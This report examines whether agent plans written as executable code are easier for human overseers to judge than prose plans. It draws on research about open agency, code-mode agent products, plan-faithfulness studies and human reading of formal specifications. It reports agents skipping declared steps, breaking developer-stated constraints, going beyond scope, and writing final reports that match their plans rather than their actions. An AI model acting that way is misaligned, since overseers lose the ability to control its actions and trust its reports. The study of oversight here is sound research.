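# Whether executable code makes AI agent plans more legible than prose

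## What is a code plan, and what would make it legible?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to complete a task, for example by running commands, querying databases, editing files or sending messages. Before acting, an agent can set out what it intends to do in two main ways. A prose plan describes the intended actions in ordinary language. A code plan is a program that the agent writes, a person can read, and a computer then runs. The overseer, or reviewer, is the person who must approve, reject or correct the plan.

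People disagree about whether code or prose better shows an overseer what an agent is about to do. Advocates of code point out that a program is exact, that software can examine it, and that it is the very thing that will run. Sceptics reply that programs are long and dense, and that many of the people who must approve them cannot read them and rely on a summary the model wrote. The dispute has become practical since 2025, as several large technology companies have shipped agents that write a single script where they used to make dozens of separate tool calls.

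### Why separate the plan from the execution

Many agents plan one step at a time, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. Their overseer either approves a stream of small requests or reads a record afterwards. Other agents show the overseer a whole plan before they act.

Eric Drexler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argued for this separation on safety grounds in 2023, calling it the open agency model. He contrasted it with a "unitary agent", a single system that holds its own goals, keeps its plans internal and possibly secret, and carries them out itself. In an open agency, generative models propose several different plans on request, and other models criticise and compare them. People choose a plan, and agents with bounded tasks, schedules and budgets carry it out in increments while independent monitors watch the results and prompt revisions. In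 *Role Architectures*, a follow-up from the same year, Drexler calls choice "a human function", which AI systems support by evaluating and explaining. One very capable model could fill several of the AI roles. Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares the arrangement to ordinary institutions, in which planning teams draw up alternatives, decision-makers pick one, and operational units work within a budget.

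Another, more mundane reason is that an agent can break down on long tasks when it plans and executes in the same context window (the text a model can take into account at once), according to Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026).

The safety case depends on plans that someone can judge, because a bad proposal is easy to discard only if someone can tell it is bad. Drexler counts it as an advantage that plans in an open agency are external descriptions rather than patterns of activity inside a neural network, and adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. But he says in a footnote that plans must "of necessity" be interpretable to the downstream components that carry them out, whereas they "(with caveats) may also be interpretable by humans". A script meets the first condition about as well as any plan could, since a computer can run it. The question for this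 report is whether humans can interpret it too.

One commenter on *The Open Agency Model* calculated how little an overseer contributes by selection alone. Picking one of N proposals conveys log₂ N bits of information about what the overseer wants. Even a choice among four billion proposals would convey only about 32 bits, or four bytes, while a plan for an advanced task takes up at least kilobytes. The model that generated the plan determines nearly everything else in it. An overseer who writes "leave out the contractors" conveys much more than one who picks option B, but must understand the plan to make a useful correction, which is why reading time is such a tight constraint. Another commenter objected that an externalised plan is not enough assurance under any architecture, and wanted researchers to inspect the model's activations at the moment it produced the plan, for evidence that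 the plan is not deceptive. That objection applies to code plans too, because a program can have effects that its author foresees and its reader does not.

### From a sentence to a script

Suppose a finance manager asks an agent to deal with overspending on travel in the sales team. In free prose, the plan might be: "I will check the team's travel spending and notify anyone who is over the limit." As numbered steps, it might be: (1) fetch the list of team members; (2) add up each person's travel expenses for the quarter; (3) send an email about each total that exceeds the limit. Pseudocode borrows the layout of a program without being something a computer can run: "for each member of the team, if spending > limit, send email". An executable script could look like this:

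```python
for person in get_team("sales"):
    items = get_expenses(person["id"], category="travel", quarter="Q3")
    spent = sum(i["amount"] for i in items if i["status"] == "approved")
    if spent > person["travel_limit"]:
        send_email(person["manager_email"], f"{person['name']} has spent {spent}")
```

A reader who knows Python can see from the code that the email goes to each person's manager. Few people would guess that from "notify anyone who is over the limit".

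Working agents use all of these forms and several in between. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents for scientific research, describes some that follow prose templates, such as a literature review followed by a hypothesis, an experimental design and validation. Biomni, a biomedical agent, writes a numbered list and then code to carry it out. ORGANA, which acts as a robot chemist, converts an ordinary description of an experiment into XDL, a formal language for chemical procedures. Ren and colleagues write that programmatic plans are reproducible and run without human interpretation, but are rigid, because a plan in a fixed notation adapts poorly to unexpected events during the run. They list transparency as a virtue of the template-driven plans but not of the programmatic ones.

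### How agents came to act by writing code

Early language-model agents mostly acted by writing a short message that named one tool and its inputs, either as a line of text in a fixed format or as JSON, a standard way of writing labelled data. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called CodeAct, in which agents write Python instead. A program can store one tool's output and pass it to the next, and it can loop and branch, so one action can replace several. The paper compared the three formats across 17 models on 82 tasks, most of which required several tools. Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The best model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and it needed about two fewer turns on average with code. On tasks that took only one tool call,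 where loops and variables don't help, code still did about as well as the alternatives or better for most models. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the large amount of code in the models' training data.

All of this concerns how well models write code. The experiment did not test whether anyone could follow that code. A CodeAct action also isn't necessarily a plan. The agent writes a piece of Python, sees the output and then writes the next piece, so an overseer who approves the first piece has not seen the rest.

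The products of 2025 and 2026 come closer to putting the whole plan in one place. *Code Mode* (Varda and Pai, September 2025) describes how the internet company Cloudflare turned an agent's tools into a programming interface and had the model write code against it. A later Cloudflare post, Carey's *Code Mode*, calls the resulting code "a compact plan". Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (2025), named after a standard for connecting agents to tools, gives an example in which switching to code cut the text a model had to process from 150,000 tokens (word fragments) to 2,000. In Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, one script checks the budgets of 20 employees, which would otherwise take 20 round trips through the model. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* takes a similar approach in JavaScript. Microsoft's *CodeAct in Agent Framework* (2026) reports a test on customer orders in which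 a single Python program took 13.2 seconds and 2,489 tokens, against 27.8 seconds and 6,890 tokens for separate calls.

Those numbers make it clear that the companies' main motives are speed and cost. Microsoft also says the code keeps the agent's reasoning "compact and auditable" because the full plan sits in one block. That may well be true, but its benchmark measured time and token use, not whether people could audit the plan.

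The vendors are wary of letting one script cover actions with consequences. In Microsoft's current design, a person must approve or refuse the whole script at once and cannot approve individual calls. Microsoft therefore recommends that developers keep tools that send email, spend money or write to live systems outside the script, so that each call can be approved separately. OpenAI also advises direct calls for such actions by default, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary", although some tools in its system can pause a running program until someone approves the call. This advice concerns whether people can approve actions separately, rather than whether they can read the script, but developers who follow it will often keep the riskiest actions out of the code plan.

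Anthropic has gone furthest towards treating a script as the plan. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can write scripts called dynamic workflows. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* (2026) describes scripts that run tens to hundreds of subagents, each of which takes a share of the work. In the product's documentation, Anthropic writes that a workflow "moves the plan into code", and the user gets a script to read and rerun. At the command line, the approval prompt lists the planned phases and includes a "View raw script" option. In auto mode, an AI classifier can approve the launch without anyone looking at the plan. The JavaScript fixes the loops and the order of work, but each subagent gets its instructions as a prompt, which is usually ordinary prose. Someone who reads the script can therefore tell how many subagents it starts and in what order, but still has to guess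 how each one will interpret its instructions.

### Legible to whom, and for what?

Legibility here means how well a given overseer can tell from a plan, in the time available, what will happen and whether it is acceptable. It therefore depends on the reader, the time and the question being asked, as well as on the plan. The five lines of Python above may be clear to an accountant who programs but not to one who does not. A reviewer who could work through a program in an afternoon may be unable to follow it in the thirty seconds before a meeting. It is often easy to tell from a script whether it deletes anything, but whether these managers should get this email may depend on office politics that appear nowhere in the script.

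One natural measure of legibility is the detection rate, the share of faulty or dangerous plans that a reviewer flags. It needs to be paired with the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who flags every plan would have a perfect detection rate.

Much of the disagreement about code comes from treating four properties as one. Ease of reading is how little effort a particular reader needs to understand what the plan will do. Precision is how few courses of action are compatible with the plan. Faithfulness is agreement between the plan and what the computer executes. Checkability is how far a tool can test the plan without relying on anyone's reading of it. For example, a simple program could list every function that the travel script calls and confirm that none of them deletes a record.

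A plan can have some of these properties and lack others. Renaming every variable in the travel script to a single letter would make it much harder to read but no less precise, faithful or checkable. A prose plan that lists every recipient and the wording of every message is precise and easy to read, but the agent may do something different. A workflow script executes as written, but a tool that examines it can trace its loops and branches but not establish what the subagents will do. Unlike the other properties, ease of reading depends on the reader. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a program and still disagree about whether it is "more legible" than a paragraph, because one means precision and the other means ease of reading for a particular colleague who has to approve it.

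That colleague might be a programmer, who can read the notation but may not know the tools the script calls or the business it serves. Or they might be a non-programmer like the finance manager in the example, who knows which expenses should count and who should be told about an overspend, but cannot confirm that the script gets either right. The knowledge needed to judge a plan and the knowledge needed to read it often belong to different people. AI systems also read plans, including the critics in Drexler's model and the classifier that approves workflows in Claude Code. Length and unfamiliar notation are much smaller obstacles for them than for people, but a person then has to decide how far to trust their assessment.

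### The claim and the objections to it

The argument for code plans is that an overseer who approves a script approves what will run, so the agent has no later step in which it could mistranslate the plan into actions. A script is also less ambiguous than a paragraph, and software can search it for forbidden operations.

However, a plan for a large task may run to hundreds of lines, and an overseer with ten minutes will read only some of them before approving the whole plan, so they may miss the one line that matters. Code is also dense, which makes even short programs easy to misread. If the ">" in the travel script is changed to "<", the script reports everyone who stayed within the limit and nobody who went over it, and a reader who already knows what the script is supposed to do can easily miss the difference. The precision of code also doesn't help readers who don't know the notation,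 who learn less from five exact lines of Python than from one vague sentence of English.

The obvious solution for an overseer in any of these positions is to ask the model what the script does. But the overseer is then reviewing prose again, and the model's summary may omit or misstate things. Because the script is exact and is what will run, the summary may look better supported than it is when nobody has compared the two.

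## What does a program settle that a prose plan leaves open?

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete customer files that nobody has used for two years, except those under legal hold, and to notify the owners. A legal hold is an instruction to preserve records because of a lawsuit or an investigation, and a company that destroys a held file can face penalties in court. The agent could present a prose plan in three steps:

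1. Find the customer files that nobody has used for two years.
2. Set aside any that are under legal hold.
3. Delete the rest and notify their owners.

Or it could present a script (the line numbers are only for reference):

```python
 1  from datetime import datetime, timedelta
 2  from company_tools import list_files, get_hold, delete_file, send_email
 3  cutoff = datetime.now() - timedelta(days=730)
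 4  def on_hold(file):
 5      try:
 6          return get_hold(file.id) is not None
 7      except Exception:
 8          return False
 9  for file in list_files("/customers"):
10      if file.last_modified >= cutoff:
11          continue
12      if on_hold(file):
13          continue
14      delete_file(file.id)
15      send_email(file.owner, f"We have deleted {file.name}.")
```

Line 1 loads Python's standard date tools, and line 2 loads four functions the company wrote for its own systems. Line 3 sets the cut-off at 730 days before the script runs. Lines 4 to 8 define a test called `on_hold`. Lines 5 and 6 try to look the file up in the legal department's register, returning "true" if it has an entry and "false" if it doesn't. If the lookup fails, perhaps because the register is offline, lines 7 and 8 catch the error and return "false". Line 9 goes through the files in the customers folder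 one at a time. Lines 10 and 11 skip any file modified since the cut-off, and lines 12 and 13 skip any file for which `on_hold` returns "true". Line 14 deletes whatever is left, and line 15 then emails the owner.

The prose plan is compatible with many programs, of which this is one. The table lists some of the decisions that separate them.

| Decision | Prose plan | Script |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as use | Opening, editing or either | Modifying (line 10) |
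| The cut-off | "Two years" | 730 days before the script starts (line 3) |
| Which files are customer files | Open | Whatever `list_files` returns for one folder (line 9) |
| Notice or deletion first | Open | Deletion (lines 14 and 15) |
| Number of emails | One per owner or one per file | One per file (line 15) |
| The hold lookup fails | Not mentioned | The file counts as not held (lines 7 and 8) |
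| An email fails | Not mentioned | The script stops, with that file already gone |

Some of these matter a great deal. The script would delete a signed contract that staff open every week but never edit. Owners hear about a deletion only when it is too late to object. The cut-off matters less, although 730 days is a day short of two years whenever the period includes a 29 February.

The worst problem is in lines 7 and 8. If the register goes offline while the script is running, every lookup during the outage fails, `on_hold` returns `False` each time, and the script deletes held files along with the rest. Changing `False` to `True` on line 8 would make the script keep any file it could not check. The prose plan leaves this case open, because "set aside any that are under legal hold" doesn't cover files whose status can't be checked.

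### One meaning for each line

The argument from precision is that each line of a program has only one defined meaning. An overseer who wonders whether "used" means opened or modified can check line 10 of the program. With only the prose plan, they would have to ask the agent or guess.

Comparing fifteen lines of code with three short sentences is a little unfair, since an agent could write a prose plan that settles every row of the table. But prose does not require this, whereas a computer cannot run "nobody has used for two years" until someone has turned it into a comparison between two dates. This is a real advantage of code, but it does not mean that anyone thought about the result. A program does something definite even in situations that its author overlooked. For example, the script stops after a failed email because Python stops at any error that the program does not handle, and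 quite possibly nobody considered the case.

A program can also specify its operations precisely without stating their purpose. Line 3 sets the period at 730 days but doesn't show why the company wants old files gone. If the aim is to save on storage, moving the files to a cheaper archive would work just as well and be much easier to undo. If a privacy rule requires erasure, archiving the files wouldn't satisfy it, and the backups may have to be erased too. The overseer would at least know which document to check from a prose plan that opened with "to comply with our retention policy". The agent can put the reason in a comment, but a comment is prose that the computer doesn't execute, so it can be wrong without causing an error.

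The script also doesn't show what the functions it calls do. The computer has the full definition of `delete_file`, but the overseer sees only the name. The function might erase a file for good or move it to a bin for thirty days. `get_hold` might cover every legal hold or only those from the last five years. `list_files` might return all the files or only the first thousand. The reader of a code plan can therefore be in much the same position as the reader of a prose plan, except that the definitions settle these questions, and a programmer with access to `company_tools` could look them up.

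### The approved plan is the one that runs

The strength of the argument from faithfulness depends on how often agents depart from their prose plans, and several 2026 studies have measured this.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) provides the evidence closest to ordinary use. It analyses 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. In 2,646 of these, the researchers could compare a stated plan with the log of what the agent did. On average, the agents never carried out 27.7% of the planned steps. This figure is rough. It may be too low because the researchers sorted steps into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so an agent that planned to edit one file and edited another would count as having kept to its plan. But a language model extracted the steps from the agents' text, and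 about a fifth of those in a hand-checked sample were not really there, which may make the figure too high.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test. Three open-weight models wrote plans and then acted one step at a time with the plan in view. A run passed only if the agent carried out every step that the researchers' software could check, in the declared order, though it could do other things in between. The pass rate ranged from 12% for Gemma 4 on software repairs to 68% for DeepSeek-V4 on web tasks. In a simulated household, 37% to 50% of runs passed when the plan had four or five steps, and 5% to 21% when it had six or seven. An all-or-nothing test is bound to get harder as plans get longer, but the drop still matters because an overseer who approves a plan expects the agent to carry out every step. The exact percentages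 deserve little weight because the software agreed only weakly with two human annotators, who agreed about as weakly with each other.

Agents also depart from plans that someone else gives them. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent on real software bugs. The agent's standard plan was to locate the bug, reproduce it with a test, patch it and validate the patch. The agent usually skipped reproduction when it ran on GPT-5 mini, and it often left steps out or took them in the wrong order when it ran on DeepSeek-V3. When the researchers cut reproduction from the plan, two of the four models tended to do it anyway. Liu and colleagues call such a plan "advisory". The model chooses each action based on everything in its context, and the plan becomes a smaller part of that context as file contents and error messages accumulate. Repeating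 the plan every five steps raised success rates.

An agent's action can differ from its stated plan even within a single step. *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a phone through its screen. In one example, the agent announced a downward swipe and swiped upwards. The baseline model did what it had said in 83.7% of the cases that a rule-based check could judge, and training aimed at the problem raised this to 89.7%.

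Agents also sometimes break explicit restrictions, such as "except those under legal hold." *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) catalogues 16,118 episodes in which a coding agent's behavior diverged from what its developer wanted. In 38% of them the agent broke a constraint the developer had stated, and in 10% it went beyond the scope of the request. These percentages cover only episodes that went wrong, so they don't show how often agents break constraints in general.

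A computer running the script will not skip line 12 just because line 9 returned a lot of text. This faithfulness is probably the best argument for code, although the computer executes lines 7 and 8 as faithfully as the others. The argument also depends on the system running the same text that the overseer approved. If the script crashes halfway, say on a failed email, the agent is likely to write a repaired version, which is a new plan that nobody has approved. If the script hands work to subagents, as Claude Code's workflows do, each subagent can depart from its own instructions in all the ways just described.

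Faithfulness also doesn't strictly require the overseer to read code. Oota and colleagues also built programs that took a model's plan and dispatched its steps in the declared order, which guaranteed the plan's structure because the model no longer controlled the sequence. DeepSeek-V4's success rate in the household tasks then rose from 48% to 84% with a plan divided into subgoals. In such a system, a person can read the steps in English and be confident about their order, but not about how the agent will carry out each one.

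Some departures from a plan are improvements. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that how far an agent strayed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed its code. Liu and colleagues describe bugs that agents fixed only when they had no plan, because the plan required a test that they kept getting wrong. An agent working from the three-step prose plan might find 40,000 matching files where everyone expected 400, and stop to ask. The script would delete all 40,000 unless someone had put a limit in it. An overseer needs to hear about departures, but the agent's final report is a poor place to look for them. In the recorded sessions, the further agents strayed from their plans, the more their final reports resembled the plan rather than the log.

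### Tools can test a script

The argument from checkability is that software can examine a program without relying on how anyone interprets it. Three common ways of doing this apply to the example.

- **Type checks** confirm that each value is of a kind that the operation accepts. Here a type check could confirm that line 10 compares one date with another, and that line 14 gives `delete_file` an identifier and not a whole file.
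- **Static checks** examine the program without running it. Here one could list every outside function that the script calls, and confirm that no path reaches `delete_file` without passing through `on_hold`.
- **Dry runs** execute the script with harmless stand-ins for the functions that change something. Here a dry run would produce a list of the files that the script would delete and the people it would email.

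Nothing comparable exists for the prose plan. Another model could read it and comment, but that is still a reading.

All of these checks can still miss the flaw in lines 7 and 8. The type check passes because `on_hold` is allowed to return "false". The static check passes because the script does call `on_hold` before every deletion. Many code-checking tools warn about a line like `except Exception`, which catches errors of every kind, but they can't detect that "false" is the dangerous answer here. A dry run while the register is working produces a correct list with no held files on it. Exposing the flaw would take a dry run in which every call to `get_hold` fails, followed by a check for held files on the list. That test is easy to write, but only someone who had already considered what happens when the register is down would think to write it.

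The dry run is more likely to catch the misreading of "used", because a manager doesn't need to know any Python to object to seeing this year's active contracts on a deletion list. But the list shows only what the script would delete at that moment. The script recalculates its cut-off on each run, and the legal department may add or lift holds between the dry run and the deletion. The script can therefore delete different files from those listed, even though its text hasn't changed since the overseer approved it. If it lists 400 files on Monday and the company moves its files to a new server overnight, resetting their modification dates, it will delete none on Tuesday. If the register is offline, it could delete files that Monday's list left out.

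Automated checking helps most when someone knows which property matters and can state it precisely enough for a tool to test. For example, a tool can check the rule "Never delete a file whose hold status is unknown," but the overseer has to judge whether a program follows "Don't delete anything we'll regret losing."

### What helps the model may not help the reader

Research on plan formats often finds that models do better with plans that resemble programs. Nearly all of it measures whether the model completes its task, not whether a person can judge the plan, so it offers little support for the claim that code is more legible.

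The results are mixed even on that question. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) took 158 web tasks that five models without a separate planner had failed in 25 attempts. One model then wrote a plan as a numbered list, a checklist, a narrative paragraph or pseudocode, and the same model or another carried it out. The researchers tried nine pairings of planner and executor, with five runs per task. Pseudocode was the best format in only one pairing, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles. There the agent solved 8.2% of the tasks at least once, against 7.6% with a checklist or a narrative, a difference of one task. The best result overall was 10.7%, with a numbered list. The researchers describe pseudocode as "not designed for human readability", but they did not test how readable any of the formats were.

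Pseudocode did much better in studies that trained models to use it. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PGPO*, fine-tuned four small models on examples with either prose plans, pseudocode plans or no plan. The pseudocode versions scored highest in 10 of 12 comparisons on household and shopping tasks. On the household tasks, plans in executable Python did worse than pseudocode for all four models, and worse than no plan in five of eight comparisons. On familiar tasks, Mistral-7B scored 75.0 with pseudocode, 72.1 with no plan and 61.4 with Python. Cao and colleagues attribute this to executable code being longer and harder for the models to write. In one example, the Python plan for heating an apple listed almost every place in the room where the apple might be.

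Wen, Guan and colleagues (2024) had earlier found much the same in *Unlocking Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models by Scaling Code-Form Planning*. They trained models on two million examples with pseudocode plans, and these models scored 25.1% higher, in relative terms, across 13 reasoning benchmarks than models trained on the same material without plans. Pseudocode also beat prose plans. Fully executable code did better than pseudocode only on simple arithmetic problems, and did worse on harder mathematics and on questions that draw on several documents.

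Wen and colleagues also examined why pseudocode beat prose by measuring how hard each text was for a model to predict, with lower scores meaning easier. Pseudocode plans were easier for the model to produce than prose plans (0.237 against 0.351). But once the plan existed, the answer was slightly easier to predict from prose (0.337 against 0.347). The advantage of pseudocode therefore lay in writing the plan, and the researchers suggest that this is partly because models see far more code than prose plans in their training data. Most human overseers, by contrast, have read more prose than code.

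These were small models, and current ones write working programs much more easily, so the poor results for executable plans may well be out of date. Wang and colleagues had already found in their CodeAct experiments that stronger models do better when they act through code. But training doesn't always favour code-like formats. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) compared plans made of headings and numbered prose steps with plans marked up by structural symbols, and a small Qwen model succeeded more often with the prose plans in both test environments.

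The pseudocode in these studies also lacks most of what makes a program attractive to an overseer. Nobody runs it, so the argument from faithfulness does not apply, and much of its precision is only apparent. The file-deletion task in this style might be:

```
for file in find_unused_files(customers, years=2):
    if not under_legal_hold(file):
        delete(file)
        notify(file.owner)
```

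This looks like a program and specifies the order of deletion and notice. But "unused" is as vague as it was in English, and the plan doesn't specify what happens when the hold lookup fails. The brevity that suits a small model comes from omitting the details an overseer most needs to see.

Formal notation can lose such details even when it improves the plan by other measures. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) had models plan web tasks either in prose or in PDDL, a formal language used in automated planning. The PDDL plans were shorter (4.4 steps on average, against 5.5 for prose), and more of their steps matched a step in a human-written plan (84.6%, against 70.6%). GPT-5 nano both wrote these plans and matched the steps. In one example, the human step is to add the highest-rated activity to a wish list. The prose plan has the agent identify the card with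 the highest rating. The PDDL plan uses `(select_top_result)`, which picks the right activity only if the results are already sorted by rating. A reader could catch that mistake by comparing the two plans, but someone who saw only the PDDL plan would have to know how the website orders its results.

A model can often fill in what a plan leaves out as it decides what to do next, but an overseer reads the plan to foresee its consequences and compare them with what they want, and a missing detail may be the one they need. In the household tasks, Oota and colleagues had an AI judge rate the quality of each plan, and the ratings barely correlated with whether the agent succeeded. A success rate does not measure whether anyone would have noticed a bad plan before it ran. Testing that requires an experiment with human readers.

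## Do people judge a plan better when it is written in a precise notation?

The ideal experiment would show people the same agent plans as code and as prose, and count how many of the bad plans they caught in each form. A search found no such experiment published between 2024 and 2026, though a few recent studies come close. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) had people accept or reject eight plans, but it compared planning systems rather than ways of writing a plan. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) compares a spreadsheet agent that shows its user a plan with one that doesn't. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), ten technical and ten non-technical people read about agent failures in three formats and explained what had gone wrong, but they didn't judge plans in advance.

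The closest test is an older robotics study. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a set of formal rules would guarantee that a team of simulated agents won a game. Participants saw the rules in three forms, including English.

### Capture the flag in temporal logic

The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for stating what a system's measurements must do over time. Engineers use it to constrain how robots and other machines behave. Two operators do most of the work. G, for "globally", means that a condition must hold throughout a period, and F, for "finally", means that it must hold at least once. A small rule for a robot in capture the flag might be:

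```
F[0,20](at flag) ∧ G[0,20](distance to red ≥ 2)
```

The sign ∧ means "and". The rule requires the robot to be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps and to stay at least two squares from the red player for all 20. A planning program can pick any route that satisfies the rule.

To win the game in the experiment, a blue agent had to avoid the red agents, reach a flag and bring it home. In each case, participants saw a starting position and a specification (a set of such rules) and chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan satisfies it but blue still loses. The small rule above would not guarantee a win, because blue could satisfy it by reaching the flag and staying there. If a red agent stood right next to the flag, no plan could satisfy the rule.

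Each participant learned the game and the notation, answered practice questions with feedback, and then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. They earned $5 plus $0.67 for each correct answer, with another $25 for the best score. Each case showed the specification as a raw formula, a decision tree, or a text version that replaced each symbol with English, put each condition on its own line and indented the nested parts. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols, so even the longest was shorter than most scripts an agent would write.

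### Most people approved too much

On average, participants judged 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would have scored about 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so calling every one valid would have scored about 50%, which is better than the average participant. Some participants did much better than others. If everyone had been equally good, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of only about 9 points.

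The form of the specification made no significant difference to accuracy. Neither did its complexity, measured by the number of symbols and the depth of nesting. A large advantage for one form would probably have shown up in 1,860 judgements, but a gap of a few points might not have. Participants still tended to prefer the English text when they rated the three forms afterwards.

The main obstacle was probably working out everything that the rules allowed, rather than reading the symbols. If the symbols had been the main obstacle, replacing them with English words should have helped, and so should already knowing them. Familiarity with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28).

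More often than not, participants judged valid specifications correctly and misjudged those that allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. It is a bad bias for an overseer, whose main job is to catch bad plans. The researchers suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer who read the file-deletion script this way would follow one old file through to line 14, see the script handle it correctly, and never ask what happens when the legal register is offline.

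Participants were slightly more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. So an overseer may not learn much by asking an expert colleague whether they are sure.

### How far this carries over to code

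The experiment is good evidence that exactness alone does not make a plan easy to judge, but much weaker evidence about Python scripts.

A script should be easier to judge than an STL formula, at least when it does the same thing every time, because the reader can follow the procedure line by line. An STL formula is a constraint, so the reader has to imagine every route it permits. A script has less of an advantage when its behaviour depends on data the reader can't see, as in the file-deletion example, because the reader again has to think through many possible cases.

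Far more people can read Python than STL, and most of the participants were new to formal methods. A professional programmer reviewing a script in a language they use every day is better placed than almost anyone in this experiment. But the scripts agents write are longer than these specifications, and a participant who had just finished the practice questions knew the rules of the game better than many reviewers know the systems a script touches.

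The English text was also a literal translation of the formula, as exact as the original and with the same nested structure. Nobody in the experiment read an ordinary prose plan like "get the flag and keep away from red", so the results don't show whether people judge loose prose better or worse than formulas. They do give some reason to doubt that translating code word for word into English would, by itself, make the code's flaws easier to see.

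Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to real robots. All the participants were new to the task, and a wrong answer cost them 67 cents. An engineer who could lose a job over a mistake would presumably check more carefully.

### Readers with training

Siu and colleagues summarise two sets of earlier experiments on people who had studied Z, a formal language for specifying software. In the 1990s, Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on the shortcuts that people use with everyday language. For example, they treated a rule as relevant because its words matched the case, even where the rule did not apply. They also reasoned less strictly when a specification referred to familiar real-world things. Reviewers can easily make the same mistake with code. A reviewer who sees `if on_hold(file)` may go by the name and skip the five lines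 that define it. The experiments also found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did, and that short courses helped people read Z but not interpret it correctly.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) found more favourable results among students taking a class on specification. The students were right 89% of the time about Z's symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations. Those are respectable scores, but the highest is for recognising symbols, which matters least to an overseer.

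Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL that deals with true-or-false conditions and the order of events. The project began after two of the team noticed a mistake in a speaker's introduction to LTL at a talk on robot planning. Neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed it. The team then ran four rounds of tests over two years, with 90 students, 57 students, 29 researchers and 11 students who reasoned aloud. The researchers they tested made errors similar to the students'.

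People made the most errors when they turned English into formulas. They did better at turning formulas into English, which favors reviewers, who mostly read. But an overseer who wants to correct a plan, or to state a property for a tool to check, has to turn English into formulas. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) describes a system in which a language model does this translation, on the grounds that the people who know what they want rarely know the notation.

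Greenman and colleagues also asked participants whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. The comparison isn't fair, because Greenman's participants already knew LTL and chose between two answers instead of three. Still, it makes sense that checking one sequence is easier than checking every sequence a rule allows. Even in this task, there were signs that people found it harder to recognise a mismatch than a match.

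Siu and colleagues propose three ways to make specifications easier to judge. The first is to reorganise or translate them into equivalent forms that suit human readers better. The second is to show example runs next to the rules, much like a dry run of a script. The third is to have people pick the valid specification from several, so that they can't simply approve the only one they are shown. Drexler's open agency model similarly has people choose between competing plans. If choosing reduces the bias towards approval, that would support the model, but the experiment did not test this.

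More active practice doesn't seem to solve the problem. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also called *STL*, tested active learning, in which people work through material themselves. People who did the active exercises did not score significantly better than people who didn't, whether or not they got feedback. Accuracy averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, but this isn't directly comparable with the earlier 45% because the follow-up used a different game.

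Two other studies are more encouraging. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (Luo and Liu, 2024) splits long formulas into a hierarchy of shorter ones, which its 25 participants understood faster and more accurately than the long versions. The researchers excluded respondents with low accuracy, so the benefit may not extend to people who struggle with the notation. For those who can read it, the result fits the common advice to break a long program into short, well-named functions.

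In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic did well at reading and writing temporal-logic queries about how a simulated car behaved. But some confused "behind" with "in front of", and others did not understand the constraints in a query and mostly ignored them. Someone who read a plan to delete files that way might miss a constraint such as "except those under legal hold".

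These good results don't necessarily contradict the capture-the-flag experiment, because explaining what a query means is a different task from judging whether it guarantees a good outcome. A person can translate every line of a rule correctly and still miss a plan that satisfies the rule but loses the game.

### Control policies written as programs

Some research on games and robot control does use ordinary program code. In this field, a policy is whatever selects a system's next action in each situation. It is usually a neural network, which nobody can read, so some researchers convert it into a short program that people can inspect.

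Papers in this area and in formal logic often call the result "interpretable" without testing whether people can interpret it. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined temporal logic with words like "interpretable" or "explainable". Of the 38 they found, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of those 25 cited relevant evidence from the social sciences, and none tested the claim on anyone other than its authors. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, found the same lack of testing for policies written as programs, and blame the cost of recruiting people who understand both programming and the task.

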